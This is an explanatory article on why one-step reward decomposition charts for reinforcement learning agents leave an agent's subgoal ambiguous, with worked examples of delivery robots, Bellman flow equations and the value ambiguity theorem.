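# Why one-step reward decomposition explanations are ambiguous about an agent's goals

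## What does a one-step reward decomposition explanation show?

A reward decomposition explanation is a chart that accounts for a single decision by a reinforcement learning agent. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and designers usually calculate it by adding up separate amounts for several concerns. A delivery robot might earn points for handing over a parcel, lose points for bumping into things and lose a few for using battery charge. For each action open to the robot at one moment, the chart separately shows the robot's predicted delivery reward, collision penalty and energy penalty.

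Readers may naturally take such a chart to show what the agent is trying to do. Whether they are right depends on what the bars measure, which takes a few definitions to explain.

### States, actions and Q-values

A state is the agent's situation at one moment. The robot's state consists of its position, its battery charge and the parcel it carries. An action is one of the moves the agent can make in a given state. After each action, the environment produces a reward and a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state.

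An action that has a low immediate reward may lead to larger rewards later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to what to do. Most of the methods discussed here instead use the Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. "Discounted" means that later rewards count for less. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten risk of a penalty of 20 on the next move contributes −2.

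Suppose the robot is three moves away from an address. Each move gives a reward of −1 for the energy used, and the third also gives 10 for the delivery. The Q-value of setting off is then −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1 + 10) = 5.39. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy needs no further planning. In each state, it takes the action with the highest Q-value, called the greedy action.

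The figure 5.39 mixes energy and delivery beyond recognition, but nothing forces anyone to mix them. The energy terms alone come to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71, the delivery term is 8.1, and the two add up to 5.39 again. This works in general because a Q-value is an expected sum, and one can group the terms of a sum in any way one likes. If the reward is a sum of components, R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), with c running over delivery, collision, energy and so on, then for any fixed policy

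Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

Each Q_c(s, a) is a component value, shown as one bar of the chart. The equation requires a fixed policy because it holds only when every component value describes the same future behaviour.

### From building agents to explaining them

Reward decomposition began as a way to build agents. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) divided an agent into subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Every subagent sends its Q-values for all available actions to a central arbitrator, which adds them up and takes the action with the largest total. Because the arbitrator receives all the values, it can choose a compromise that no subagent ranks first, which it couldn't find if subagents only recommended actions. A subagent can also sometimes ignore much of the state. For example, a subagent that predicts collisions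 may not need the parcel's address.

Russell and Zimdars also found that the combined policy is optimal if each subagent uses Sarsa, which learns from the action the whole agent actually takes next. Ordinary Q-learning instead assumes that the next action will be the one with the highest value for that subagent, and the combined policy is then suboptimal.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses the same split for a different purpose, to explain an agent's choices. In its opening example, a car in a racing game swerves, and an observer cannot tell whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. The Q-values show only that the agent rated swerving above driving straight. With separate bars for progress and crashes, the observer can see which one accounts for the difference. If the two actions have about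 the same expected progress but very different expected crash penalties, the obstacle explains the swerve.

Many environments have rewards that are easy to decompose. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the agent that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, whose reward summed more than ten measures, including net worth, kills, deaths and assists. The designers had already written down these components, which ordinary training adds together before giving the agent its reward.

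### How the agent learns the component values

Earlier training rules did not guarantee that the bars would describe the policy the trained agent follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore used a rule they call decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ, which they adapted from work on teams of cooperating agents by replacing team members with reward types. The agent keeps one table of estimates per reward type and corrects all of them after every move.

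A robot has two reward components, delivery and collision, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. It has just taken action a in state s, received no reward of either kind, and arrived in state s′, where it can turn left or right. Its current estimates for s′ are 8 for delivery and −6 for collision if it turns left, and 5 and −1 if it turns right. It then updates its estimates for taking a in s.

1. Add up the components for each action in s′. Left comes to 2 and right to 4.
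2. Find the action with the highest total, written a⁺. Here it is right.
3. For every component, compute a target from that one action: the component's own reward just received plus γ times its value for a⁺, or r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺). The delivery target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the collision target is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.
4. Move each old estimate Q_c(s, a) part of the way to its target. If the old delivery estimate was 3 and the learning rate is one half, the new one is 3.75.

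The second step matters most because it uses the same action for every component. Turning left has the higher delivery value (8 against 5), but the delivery estimate moves towards the value of turning right because the agent as a whole would turn right. If each component used its own highest-valued action instead, delivery would use the 8 from turning left and collision the −1 from turning right, giving a total of 7 that doesn't match any action the robot can take.

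Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that drQ converges when the agent stores its values in a table. Each component estimate converges, with probability 1, to that component's true value under the optimal policy. This requires the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps updating every combination of state and action indefinitely and that the learning rate shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly. Part of the proof needed a new argument, because standard proofs rely on every update shrinking the remaining error in a certain sense, and drQ appears to lack that property early in training. The property does hold after a finite number of updates, which is enough to prove convergence.

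For problems too large for a table, a version of the method called drDQN uses neural networks. It follows the same four steps but estimates the values instead of looking them up. The theorem does not extend to drDQN. Most agents that people would want explained use neural networks, so in practice the accuracy of the bars should be checked.

### Comparing two actions

A full chart has one bar for every component of every action, so it quickly becomes a lot to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined two smaller explanations of why the agent prefers one action to another.

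The reward difference explanation, or RDX, subtracts the component values of one action from those of the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive difference is a reason to choose a₁, and a negative one is a reason not to. Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy loading bay or a longer route along the corridor, and its reward has five components.

| Component | Shortcut | Corridor | Difference |
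|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 20 | 14 | +6 |
| Punctuality | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Energy | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Collision | −9 | −2 | −7 |
| Noise | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total (Q-value) | 12 | 10 | +2 |

The robot takes the shortcut, by a margin of 2. The last column is the RDX.

The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) reduces the column to the differences that are enough to account for the preference. It has a positive part and a negative part. The shortcut's disadvantages are 7 for collision and 1 for noise, which total 8. The positive part is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds 8, and a quick way to find it is to add advantages from the largest down. Delivery alone gives 6, which is not enough. Delivery and punctuality together give 9, so the positive part is {+6, +3} and energy is left out.

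The negative part shows why all of those advantages were necessary. Removing the smallest member of the positive part leaves 6, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call the just-insufficient advantage. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages that together exceed 6. Collision alone is 7, so the negative part is {−7}. In words, the explanation is that the robot takes the shortcut because the gains in delivery and punctuality outweigh the extra collision risk, and the delivery gain alone would not have been enough.

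Three bars now replace five (or ten, counting both actions). If every difference is needed to justify the choice, the MSX is as long as the RDX. If every difference favours the chosen action, there are no disadvantages to outweigh, so Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both parts of the MSX empty, although the strict inequality in their formula would keep one bar. An earlier definition by other researchers needed larger sets because it assumed the worst possible value for any reason it left out. The MSX instead uses the values the agent predicted, because those values produced the preference.

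### One choice, but the whole future

"One-step" describes what the chart explains, which is one choice in one state. Reward decomposition is therefore a local explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes local explanations, which analyse specific decisions, from global ones, which convey an agent's general strategy.

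Each bar covers rewards well beyond the next step. It is the discounted sum of one type of reward that the agent expects to receive, under its own policy, until the task ends or discounting makes later rewards negligible. In the example of the robot three moves from its address, the delivery bar for setting off is 8.1, all of it from a reward the robot expects two moves after the current one.

Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) write in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations* that one-step methods fail to consider the agent's future behaviour. The values in the chart do include future rewards, but the chart doesn't show where the agent will go, in what order, or when it will receive each reward. For example, a delivery bar of 8.1 could represent a reward of 10 two steps away or a reward of 9 one step away. Rietz and colleagues conclude that this missing information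 can make one-step explanations ambiguous. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* about explaining robots, whose intermediate goals vary as they work.

### Four meanings of "the agent's goal"

A user who asks for an agent's goal may want any of four things, and a chart gives different information about each.

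The user may want to know the agent's subgoal, meaning what it is heading for now, such as a particular door, the charging station or the next parcel. This question is often urgent in practice, because someone deciding whether to stop a robot needs to know where it is going. The chart has no bar for the subgoal, because each bar stands for a kind of reward, and the agent may be able to get the same kind in several places. For example, a "delivery" bar doesn't show which of two addresses the robot is heading for.

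The user may instead want to know the agent's priorities, meaning how it trades one reward component against another. An RDX chart is most useful for this question because it shows one such trade. In the loading bay, the robot accepted 7 points of extra expected collision penalty for 10 points of gains elsewhere. Septon and colleagues found in user studies that reward decomposition helped people identify agents' priorities. But a priority is supposed to hold beyond the two actions and one state that the chart covers.

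The training reward is the function that the designers wrote and trained the agent on. The names of the bars come from it, so a user who sees a bar marked "collision" learns that the designers chose to score collisions. Such information can be useful even to the designers, as Juozapaitis and colleagues found with Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. The reward gives 100 points for a safe landing and takes away 100 for a crash. It also contains shaping rewards, which make learning easier by, for instance, rewarding the agent for being near the landing pad or penalizing it for flying too fast. The researchers expected crash prevention to dominate close to the pad, but the speed and distance rewards made up the MSX there. They report that the real landing reward hardly influenced the agent's decisions there or elsewhere.

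They took this as a warning to practitioners, who care about landings and added the hints only as a means to that end. The warning is fair, but the chart established only which components separated the two actions, not that the agent was indifferent to crashing. The agent landed safely and consistently, and the crash difference would also be near zero if the agent expected to land safely after either action.

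The last candidate is the learned objective: what the trained agent pursues in situations unlike its training, which may differ from the training reward. If every address in the robot's training had a blue sign on the door, its network may have learned to predict delivery reward wherever there is a blue sign. When the robot faced a broom cupboard with a blue sign, the chart would then show a tall bar marked "delivery". The bar would correctly show the network's prediction, but a user who trusted the label would be wrong about what the robot was pursuing.

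### Where the method stands in 2025 and 2026

Reward decomposition has become the usual way to explain an agent's choice in terms of reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Ten of them explain single actions by the reward the agent expects, and eight of those use reward decomposition. The survey includes an RDX for a robot working alongside a person, which uses four types of reward to compare two actions that affect the robot's speed. The method is also spreading to new fields. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey for engineers of future radio networks, presents drQ, the RDX and the MSX, and calls reward decomposition a "promising avenue" for gaining insight into learning agents. Work from 2025 combines reward decomposition with a technique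 that tests neural networks for human concepts, and its stated aim is to produce goal-oriented explanations.

Neither of the two 2026 surveys mentions the ambiguity when describing reward decomposition. Saulières cites the work of Rietz and colleagues as an example of combining the method with a hierarchy of policies, but doesn't mention the problem that the hierarchy was meant to solve. Xiao and colleagues list drQ as a global method in their overview table, which is odd because each of its two explanations compares a pair of actions in a single state. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) are slightly more cautious in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They describe decomposed rewards as information about "the agent's objectives", but add that people need further explanatory steps before they can act on it. They suggest tracing which training experiences shaped each bar, which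 would help with debugging but would not reveal the subgoal.

Saulières goes furthest in the other direction, writing that to understand a choice it is "sufficient" to look at the type of reward the agent seeks to maximise. This cannot be quite right by the method's own definitions, because a drQ agent maximises the sum of all the reward types, not any single type. In the loading bay, the shortcut's largest gain was 6 points, in delivery. An agent that weighed only that gain against the shortcut's disadvantages of 8 points would have taken the corridor instead.

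## How can agents with different goals produce the same chart?

In this example, a delivery robot in a small hospital is at a junction, carrying a parcel. It can go forward, towards the wards, or return to its dock, which ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Each move gives a reward of −1 for energy use, and a delivery gives +10. A collision gives −20 but doesn't stop the robot from completing its delivery. To keep the arithmetic simple, rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

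### Three robots at one junction

The corridor forks one move past the junction. The north and south wards are on different branches, each two moves beyond the fork and so three moves from the junction. Each route has a 10% risk of one collision. Robot A earns its delivery reward only at the north ward, and robot B only at the south ward. Each robot has learned the best policy for its own reward, and its component values are exactly right.

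If robot A goes forward, it will make a delivery (+10), use three moves (−3) and run a one-in-ten risk of losing 20 points (−2). If it docks, it will use one move and nothing else will happen. The same sums hold for robot B, so the two robots have the same chart:

| Component | Forward | Dock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Energy | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Collision | −2 | 0 | −2 |
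| Total (Q-value) | 5 | −1 | +6 |

The last column is the RDX, which is the same for both robots, as is the MSX. The positive part of the MSX is the delivery bar alone, because it outweighs the disadvantages, which add up to 4. The negative part is one of the two −2 bars, and Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by lexicographic order. Because the RDX and the MSX can always be computed from the chart, neither can distinguish two robots that have the same chart.

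A cleaner who has just mopped the north corridor needs to stop robot A and can ignore robot B. The cleaner can't use the chart to tell the robots apart, although every number in it is correct.

Robot C also delivers to the north ward, but it has no pass for the main door. After the fork it has to go to the porter's lodge, pick up a keycard and enter the ward by a side door. This also takes three moves and carries a 10% collision risk. The keycard earns no reward, so the chart has no bar for it and again shows +10, −3, −2 against 0, −1, 0.

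The keycard still strongly affects robot C's values. If someone took it from the lodge and the robot knew, the delivery bar for going forward would drop from 10 to 0 and the robot would dock instead. The delivery bar therefore includes the keycard's importance, but a user cannot see it there. Robots A and C have the same training reward and the same priorities, and differ only in their subgoal as they leave the junction. Robots A and B also differ in their training reward.

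### What a single bar can hide

The delivery bar of +10 doesn't even show that the robot expects to make one delivery. It would be just as tall in each of these cases:

- The robot is certain to make one delivery worth 10.
- It has a half chance of making a delivery worth 20, and otherwise delivers nothing.
- It will drop off ten letters worth 1 each.
- It will deliver two parcels worth 10 each and lose 10 for leaving a third at the wrong bed, if the designers count that penalty under "delivery".

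A hospital manager would probably object to the second and fourth robots, and would need more than the bar to find them.

Other ways of splitting a Q-value reveal some of these differences. *Temporal reward decomposition* splits it by the time step at which each reward is expected, so it would show the ten letters as separate amounts if the robot dropped them off at different times. It wouldn't distinguish a guaranteed reward of 10 from a 50% chance of 20 at the same step, because both have an expected value of 10. To tell them apart, the user would need the probabilities of the possible rewards. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) distinguishes its own method, which predicts the expected reward at each future step, from work that predicts the probability distribution over all future rewards.

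The collision bar is ambiguous in a similar way, so a user can't tell from it how much the robot prioritizes avoiding collisions. A bar of −2 could mean a 10% risk of a collision with a penalty of 20, a 1% risk of one with a penalty of 200, or a scrape that is certain to happen and has a penalty of 2. The robot with the 200-point penalty weighs a collision a hundred times as heavily as the robot with the 2-point penalty, but their bars are equally long. To recover the expected number of collisions, a user has to divide the bar by the size of the penalty, which the chart doesn't show.

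The other bars narrow down the robot's possible goals a little. An energy bar of −3 means that the robot will make three moves on average, so it can't be visiting ten separate rooms to drop off ten letters. But a robot that will make either one move or five, with equal probability, has the same bar as one that will always make three.

### Why a few bars leave so much open

All of these cases come from the same piece of mathematics. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review a quantity called the successor representation, which is the number of times an agent expects to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Write M(s, a, x) for the expected visits to state x after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If R(x) is the reward for arriving in x, then

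Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) R(x),

where the sum runs over all states x. In words, a Q-value is expected visits multiplied by rewards and added up. The table of visits depends on the policy but not on the rewards, and *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that one can therefore use it to value a learned policy under any reward function. That includes a function containing only one component, so each bar of the chart is

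Q_c(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) R_c(x).

Every bar for a given action uses the same visits M, and only the rewards R_c change from bar to bar.

For robot A going forward, the terms of these sums are as follows:

| Component | Fork | North corridor | North ward | Sum (the bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Energy | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Collision | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

The chart keeps only the last column. The middle columns would be headed "south corridor" and "south ward" for robot B, and for robot C "porter's lodge" would replace "north corridor", but adding up the rewards removes the places. Carvalho and colleagues describe the same loss in general terms, noting that a value function replaces individual sequences of rewards with their totals. They also contrast stored predictions of this kind with a model of the environment, which an agent can run forward to answer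 almost any question about the future if it has enough computing time. An agent can look up a stored prediction quickly but can use it to answer only certain questions, and a Q-value is designed to predict only the amount of reward.

The user's problem is like solving a set of linear equations with too many unknowns. Each bar gives one equation, and the unknowns are the visits. With robots A and B, the user may not know the rewards either. Someone who looked up robot A's reward function would learn that only the north ward gives a reward, and could then conclude from the +10 bar that the robot was going there. But if a robot receives 10 at either ward, the user can't tell from a +10 bar which ward it is going to, even after reading the reward function.

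Let f be its expected visits to the fork, n and s its visits to the north and south corridors, N and S its visits to the two wards, and k and m the expected collisions in the north and south corridors. The three bars for going forward give three equations:

1. Delivery: 10N + 10S = 10.
2. Energy: f + n + s + N + S = 3.
3. Collision: 20k + 20m = 2.

The bars alone leave at least four of the seven unknowns free. A user who knows the building can add more equations. Going forward always leads to the fork, so f = 1. From the fork the robot enters one corridor or the other, so n + s = f. If it can't turn round in a corridor, N = n and S = s. The collision risk is 10% in each corridor, so k = 0.1n and m = 0.1s.

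These six equations reduce the seven unknowns to one: n, the probability of going north. The chart's three bars don't determine n. Since n + s = 1, the delivery equation becomes 10 = 10, the energy equation becomes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the collision equation becomes 2 = 2. All three hold for every value of n between 0 and 1, so a user who already knows the building learns nothing from the chart about which ward the robot will visit.

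Equations like those for the corridors are called Bellman flow equations. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) writes them in the form

Σ_a v(x, a) = p₀(x) + γ Σ T(x | y, a) v(y, a),

where v(x, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state x, p₀(x) is the probability of starting in x, and T(x | y, a) is the probability that action a in state y leads to x. The second sum runs over all previous states y and actions a. The equation is a form of bookkeeping: an agent can only leave a state as often as it starts there or arrives there.

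*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of all visit counts that satisfy these equations as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have many dimensions. For the robot that earns 10 at either ward, the shape is just a line segment. Every point on it fits the chart, from always going north at one end to always going south at the other, with robots that sometimes do each in between.

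In a larger building, the visit counts can differ in many more ways without changing the chart. With 1,000 locations and four actions in each, the agent has 4,000 visit counts. The 1,000 flow equations, one per location, leave 3,000 of these free. If the reward has five components, the bars for one action can fix at most five of those 3,000.

The complete table of visits would settle the question. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* points out that there is a one-to-one correspondence between a policy and its table of visits, because the probability of taking an action in a state is the number of times the agent takes it there divided by the total number of visits to that state. At the fork, that is n divided by f. The formula is undefined in states the agent never visits, so the policy there stays unknown, but this hardly matters to someone asking where the robot will go. Explanation researchers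 use both factors of the product. Saulières counts 16 papers that explain an action by the states expected to follow it, more than the number that explain it by expected reward.

### The same gap in reverse

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer rewards from behaviour, met this problem earlier. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied this approach to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each trip by 22 totals, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. Each total resembles a bar of a chart because it adds up one kind of thing over a whole journey and leaves out where it happened.

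Ziebart and colleagues observe that many policies lead to the same totals, and that any one policy can be optimal for many reward functions. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and all behaviour is equally good. They also cite an earlier result by Abbeel and Ng that two policies with the same totals always perform equally well if the reward depends only on those totals. This is why the chart can leave out the destination and still be correct. The reward function doesn't include a wet floor, so the robot's two futures earn the same reward even though the cleaner cares about the difference.

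One way to handle the ambiguity is to choose the maximum entropy distribution, the probability distribution over routes that matches the totals and is otherwise as even as possible. For the robot that earns 10 at either ward, it gives each ward a probability of one half. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but it doesn't establish how the robot behaves, since the robot may go north every time.

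Even this neutral guess depends on how one sets it up. In an example from the paper, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first step. The maximum entropy model spreads probability over whole routes, so it gives each route a probability of one third. An older model spreads probability over actions, so it gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. Two people could therefore start from the same values, assume nothing more about the driver, and disagree about how likely each route is.

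Ziebart and colleagues proposed a way to infer drivers' destinations, but it uses the part of the route already driven, and a chart contains no information about places.

### When the chart does identify the future

Sometimes the equations have only one solution. For example, if the hospital had a single ward at the end of a single corridor, a full delivery bar would show where the robot was going and which route it would take.

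An agent's goal can also be easier to infer when the alternatives are unequal. Suppose the south ward were five moves from the junction instead of three, and the robot still earned 10 at either. The expected number of moves would then be 3n + 5(1 − n). Setting this equal to 3 gives n = 1, so an energy bar of −3, if accurate, would show a user who knew both distances that the robot was certain to go north. A bar of −4 would give n = ½, so an error of one point would change the answer from "certainly north" to "could be either".

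In Cliffworld, a grid that Juozapaitis and colleagues used as a test environment, the "treasure" component gives a reward of 1 for a nearly empty chest and 15 for a full one. The two chests share a label, but the size of the bar can distinguish them. Reaching either chest ends the episode, so the agent can collect only one. In the version without random movement, if the agent always takes the same action in the same cell, any accurate treasure bar above 1 must come from the full chest. The bar also shows the delay. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a value of about 14.1 is 15 × 0.99⁶, so the agent expects the treasure after six steps of discounting. But if several paths of that length lead to the chest, the treasure bar alone doesn't show which one the agent will take.

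The conclusion is weaker if randomness is involved. For example, without discounting, a treasure bar of 8 would be consistent with an equal chance of reaching either chest, because the average of their values, 1 and 15, is 8.

A bar of 0 can also be informative. Collision rewards are never positive, so nothing can cancel a penalty. If the collision bar is accurate and exactly 0, the robot expects no collisions. An accurate delivery bar of 0 shows that the robot expects no deliveries only if the designers never put penalties under "delivery".

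A user who has the map and the reward function can test whether a chart answers a particular question, such as how often the robot will visit the north ward. The flow equations and the bars are all linear, so the user can apply linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values of a sum subject to linear constraints. This gives the highest and lowest number of visits to the north ward consistent with everything the user knows. If the two numbers are equal, the chart answers the question. For the robot with two equally distant wards, they are 1 and 0, so the chart gives no information about whether the robot will visit the north ward. Most people looking at a chart won't have the equations they need to run this test.

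### What if the user has every Q-value?

So far the user has seen one chart, which covers only one state. Charts for other states could help distinguish the robots. One move later, at the fork, the charts for robots A and B will differ because turning north is better for A and turning south is better for B. A user with the Q-values for every state could check the fork without waiting for the robot to reach it.

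In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an agent's actions by the outcome it is trying to bring about. Their value ambiguity theorem shows that when an environment has several optimal policies, no general method can recover that outcome after training from the Q-values alone.

The proof is a small counterexample, an undiscounted chain of decisions that starts in state s₀, where the agent can go left or right. Going left leads to a state where the first action gives a reward of 2 and the second gives 1. Going right leads to a state where the first action gives 1 and the second gives 2.

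1. In the left room, the best choice is the first exit, so the room is worth 2.
2. In the right room, the best choice is the second exit, so that room is also worth 2.
3. The Q-values of going left and going right from s₀ are therefore both 2.
4. The agent has to break the tie somehow. One agent always goes left and another always goes right.

The two agents have the same Q-values in every state, but they end up in different places. Any method that takes only the Q-values as input must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. This result is stronger than the hospital example with robots A and B, whose complete tables differ. The result does apply to the robot that earns 10 at either ward.

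Ties are common in simple environments. In an open grid, ten shortest routes lead to a destination three cells east and two cells north. Yau and colleagues found two equally good policies in Taxi, a standard simulation in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off. Symmetry can also produce near-ties, such as when a navigation agent stands midway between two targets. Neural networks rarely give exactly equal values, so a small estimation error will usually decide which way the agent goes. The full set of Q-values then identifies the choice, but only through a difference that a user would probably dismiss as noise.

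### How far the theorem reaches

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one reviewer objected that a single counterexample shows that recovering the future is sometimes impossible, but not that it is always impossible when there are several optimal policies. Two other reviewers judged the proofs correct.

Both judgments seem right. One failure is enough to rule out a method that works in every environment, and the chain provides one. But a user won't necessarily fail in every environment with a tie. If two optimal routes lead to the same ward, the user can name the destination without knowing the route. The objecting reviewer added that even on the narrower reading, the result casts doubt on how useful such explanations are.

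The theorem also limits what the user has. Someone with three things could work out the future after all:

- the Q-value of every action in every state, from which to find the best actions
- a model of the environment, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each new state
- the agent's rule for breaking ties

The user would start in the current state, pick the action the agent would pick, use the model to find the next state, and repeat. In the chain, the user lacks only the tie-breaking rule "go left". If the environment involves chance, a single simulated run shows only one possible future, so the user would need many runs to estimate the probabilities. If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, simulation can show how likely each ward is but not which one comes next.

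During training, the proposed method records expected visits in a *belief map*. The same reviewer asked what this adds to simulating the agent, which the reviewer called "a pretty easy thing to do". The authors replied that the agent's implicit picture of its environment may differ from the real environment, and that simulating the agent in the real environment would not show the difference. The reviewer accepted that one can engineer such cases but wanted more evidence that they arise in realistic settings.

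Simulation is easy in a grid world, but in a working hospital it requires a good model of doors, lifts and people, which the robot may not have because drQ never builds a model. The theorem therefore leaves mainly researchers with a way to resolve the ambiguity. People who see only the chart have less information than the proof assumes, because they lack the Q-values for the other states. They may be unable to tell where an agent is going even when it has only one optimal policy, as with robot A, whose chart at the junction matches robot B's.

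### Does splitting the reward by type break the tie?

The counterexample uses total Q-values, but a reward decomposition chart also shows the components of each total. Whether these components help distinguish the agents' goals depends on what the rewards in the chain are for.

We can add an earlier state in which the agent chooses between entering the chain and stopping for a reward of 0. With undivided rewards, the value of entering is 2, whichever way the agent will turn at s₀. If the 2 on the left is for a delivery and the 2 on the right is for returning a trolley, an agent that will turn left has a delivery bar of 2 and a trolley bar of 0 for entering the chain, while an agent that will turn right has a delivery bar of 0 and a trolley bar of 2. Splitting the reward this way removes the ambiguity, so the user can see one step ahead which way the agent will turn.

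If both rewards are for deliveries, the delivery bar is 2 in either case, so splitting the reward by type doesn't distinguish the two agents. Adding components doesn't help if the two futures contain the same mixture of rewards. For example, if each side gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 1 for a trolley, both agents have bars of 1 and 1. Splitting by type separates two equally good futures only when their totals differ for at least one type.

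At s₀ itself, the split is less useful even in the favourable case. The chart shows 2 for delivery if the agent goes left and 2 for the trolley if it goes right. The user learns what each direction offers, but not why the agent would pick one over the other, because the totals are equal. The RDX is +2 and −2, and there is no MSX because the advantage does not exceed the disadvantage.

The favourable case also depends on how drQ breaks ties. In their convergence proof, Juozapaitis and colleagues refer to "the" optimal policy, but there can be several. All of them have the same total, but their components can differ, as the delivery and trolley bars show. The tie-breaking rule used in the updates then determines which future the bars describe. If the rule selects left and right equally often, the bars for entering the chain average out at 1 for delivery and 1 for the trolley. Those numbers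 are accurate for an agent that goes left or right with equal probability at s₀, but wrong for one that always turns left.

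## What did experiments on the ambiguity find, and does naming the subgoal remove it?

The hospital robots are an invented example with exact component values. Rietz and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in an agent that had learned its values with neural networks. They then built a second agent that displays its current subgoal next to the chart and compared the two.

### Two targets and one obstacle

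The agent drives around a simulated 12 m by 12 m arena in steps of 0.25 m north, south, east or west. It has to visit one target on the left and one on the right, in either order, while keeping away from an obstacle. A target counts as visited once the agent comes within 0.4 m of it. The episode ends when the agent has visited both targets or run out of time. The state consists of the positions of the agent, the obstacle and the two targets, plus two flags. Flag i switches from 0 to 1 when the agent visits the left target, and flag j does the same for the right target.

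The reward has two components. The first is for navigation:

R_nav = −10 − (1 − i) × (distance to left target) − (1 − j) × (distance to right target)

Each step therefore costs 10 points, plus one point for every metre between the agent and each target it has yet to visit. The second component penalizes the agent for being near the obstacle:

R_obs = −20 × 1/(2πσ²) × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle and σ is a constant that sets how far the penalty spreads. If σ were 1 m, the penalty for a step would be 3.2 points at the obstacle's centre, 1.9 points one metre away and 0.4 points two metres away.

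The navigation component adds up the distances to both targets, so by itself it doesn't show which one the agent is heading for. Suppose the targets are 3 m east and 3 m west of the centre. At the centre, the navigation reward is −10 − 3 − 3 = −16. One step east, it is −10 − 3.25 − 2.75, which is also −16, and it is the same everywhere on the straight line between the targets. The immediate navigation reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one side, so any preference must come from later rewards.

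### The chart at the centre

Rietz and colleagues trained a drQ agent on this task until its running success rate reached 100%. They then placed it at the exact centre of the arena with both targets still to visit. The agent's chart showed a slight preference for East over West and very small obstacle bars.

They describe two futures a viewer might read into this chart. In the first, the agent drives east to the right target, and the obstacle on the left hardly matters for now. In the second, it takes one step away from the obstacle and then drives to the left target. A viewer might expect larger obstacle bars in the second case, but can't be sure that small bars rule it out. Someone supervising a real robot can't always wait to find out, because they may have to stop it before it gets near the obstacle.

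The researchers then kept the agent at the centre and changed only j, setting it to 1 as if the agent had already visited the right target. The obstacle bars became noticeably longer, and the navigation bars became shorter because the agent had only one target left to reach. (Both components are always negative, so a longer bar means a larger expected penalty.) The agent chose South, and Rietz and colleagues argue that even a viewer who knew it was heading for the left target couldn't tell from the chart why it preferred South to North or West.

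### What can a small obstacle bar mean?

The agent has to visit both targets, so every successful episode includes a trip to the left side. The small obstacle bars can't mean the obstacle is irrelevant to the rest of the episode. They could be small because the agent will pass the obstacle late or take a detour around it, or because the network's estimates are wrong.

A simplified layout helps to separate these explanations. Suppose the obstacle is 1.5 m west of the centre, the targets are 3 m to either side, and each pass costs a single penalty of 10. An agent that visits the right target first passes the obstacle once, on its 30th move. An agent that visits the left target first passes it twice, on its 6th and 18th moves, because it has to come back. After the edit, the agent only has to go left, so it passes the obstacle once, on its 6th move. The obstacle bars would be as follows:

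| Discount factor | Right target first | Left target first | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −2.3 | −11.9 | −7.7 |
| 0.99 | −7.5 | −17.9 | −9.5 |
| 1 (no discounting) | −10 | −20 | −10 |

In the experiment, the obstacle bars grew after the edit. This fits an agent that goes right first and discounts later penalties. If the agent went left first, the bars should have shrunk at any discount factor, because the edit removes its second pass and leaves the first unchanged.

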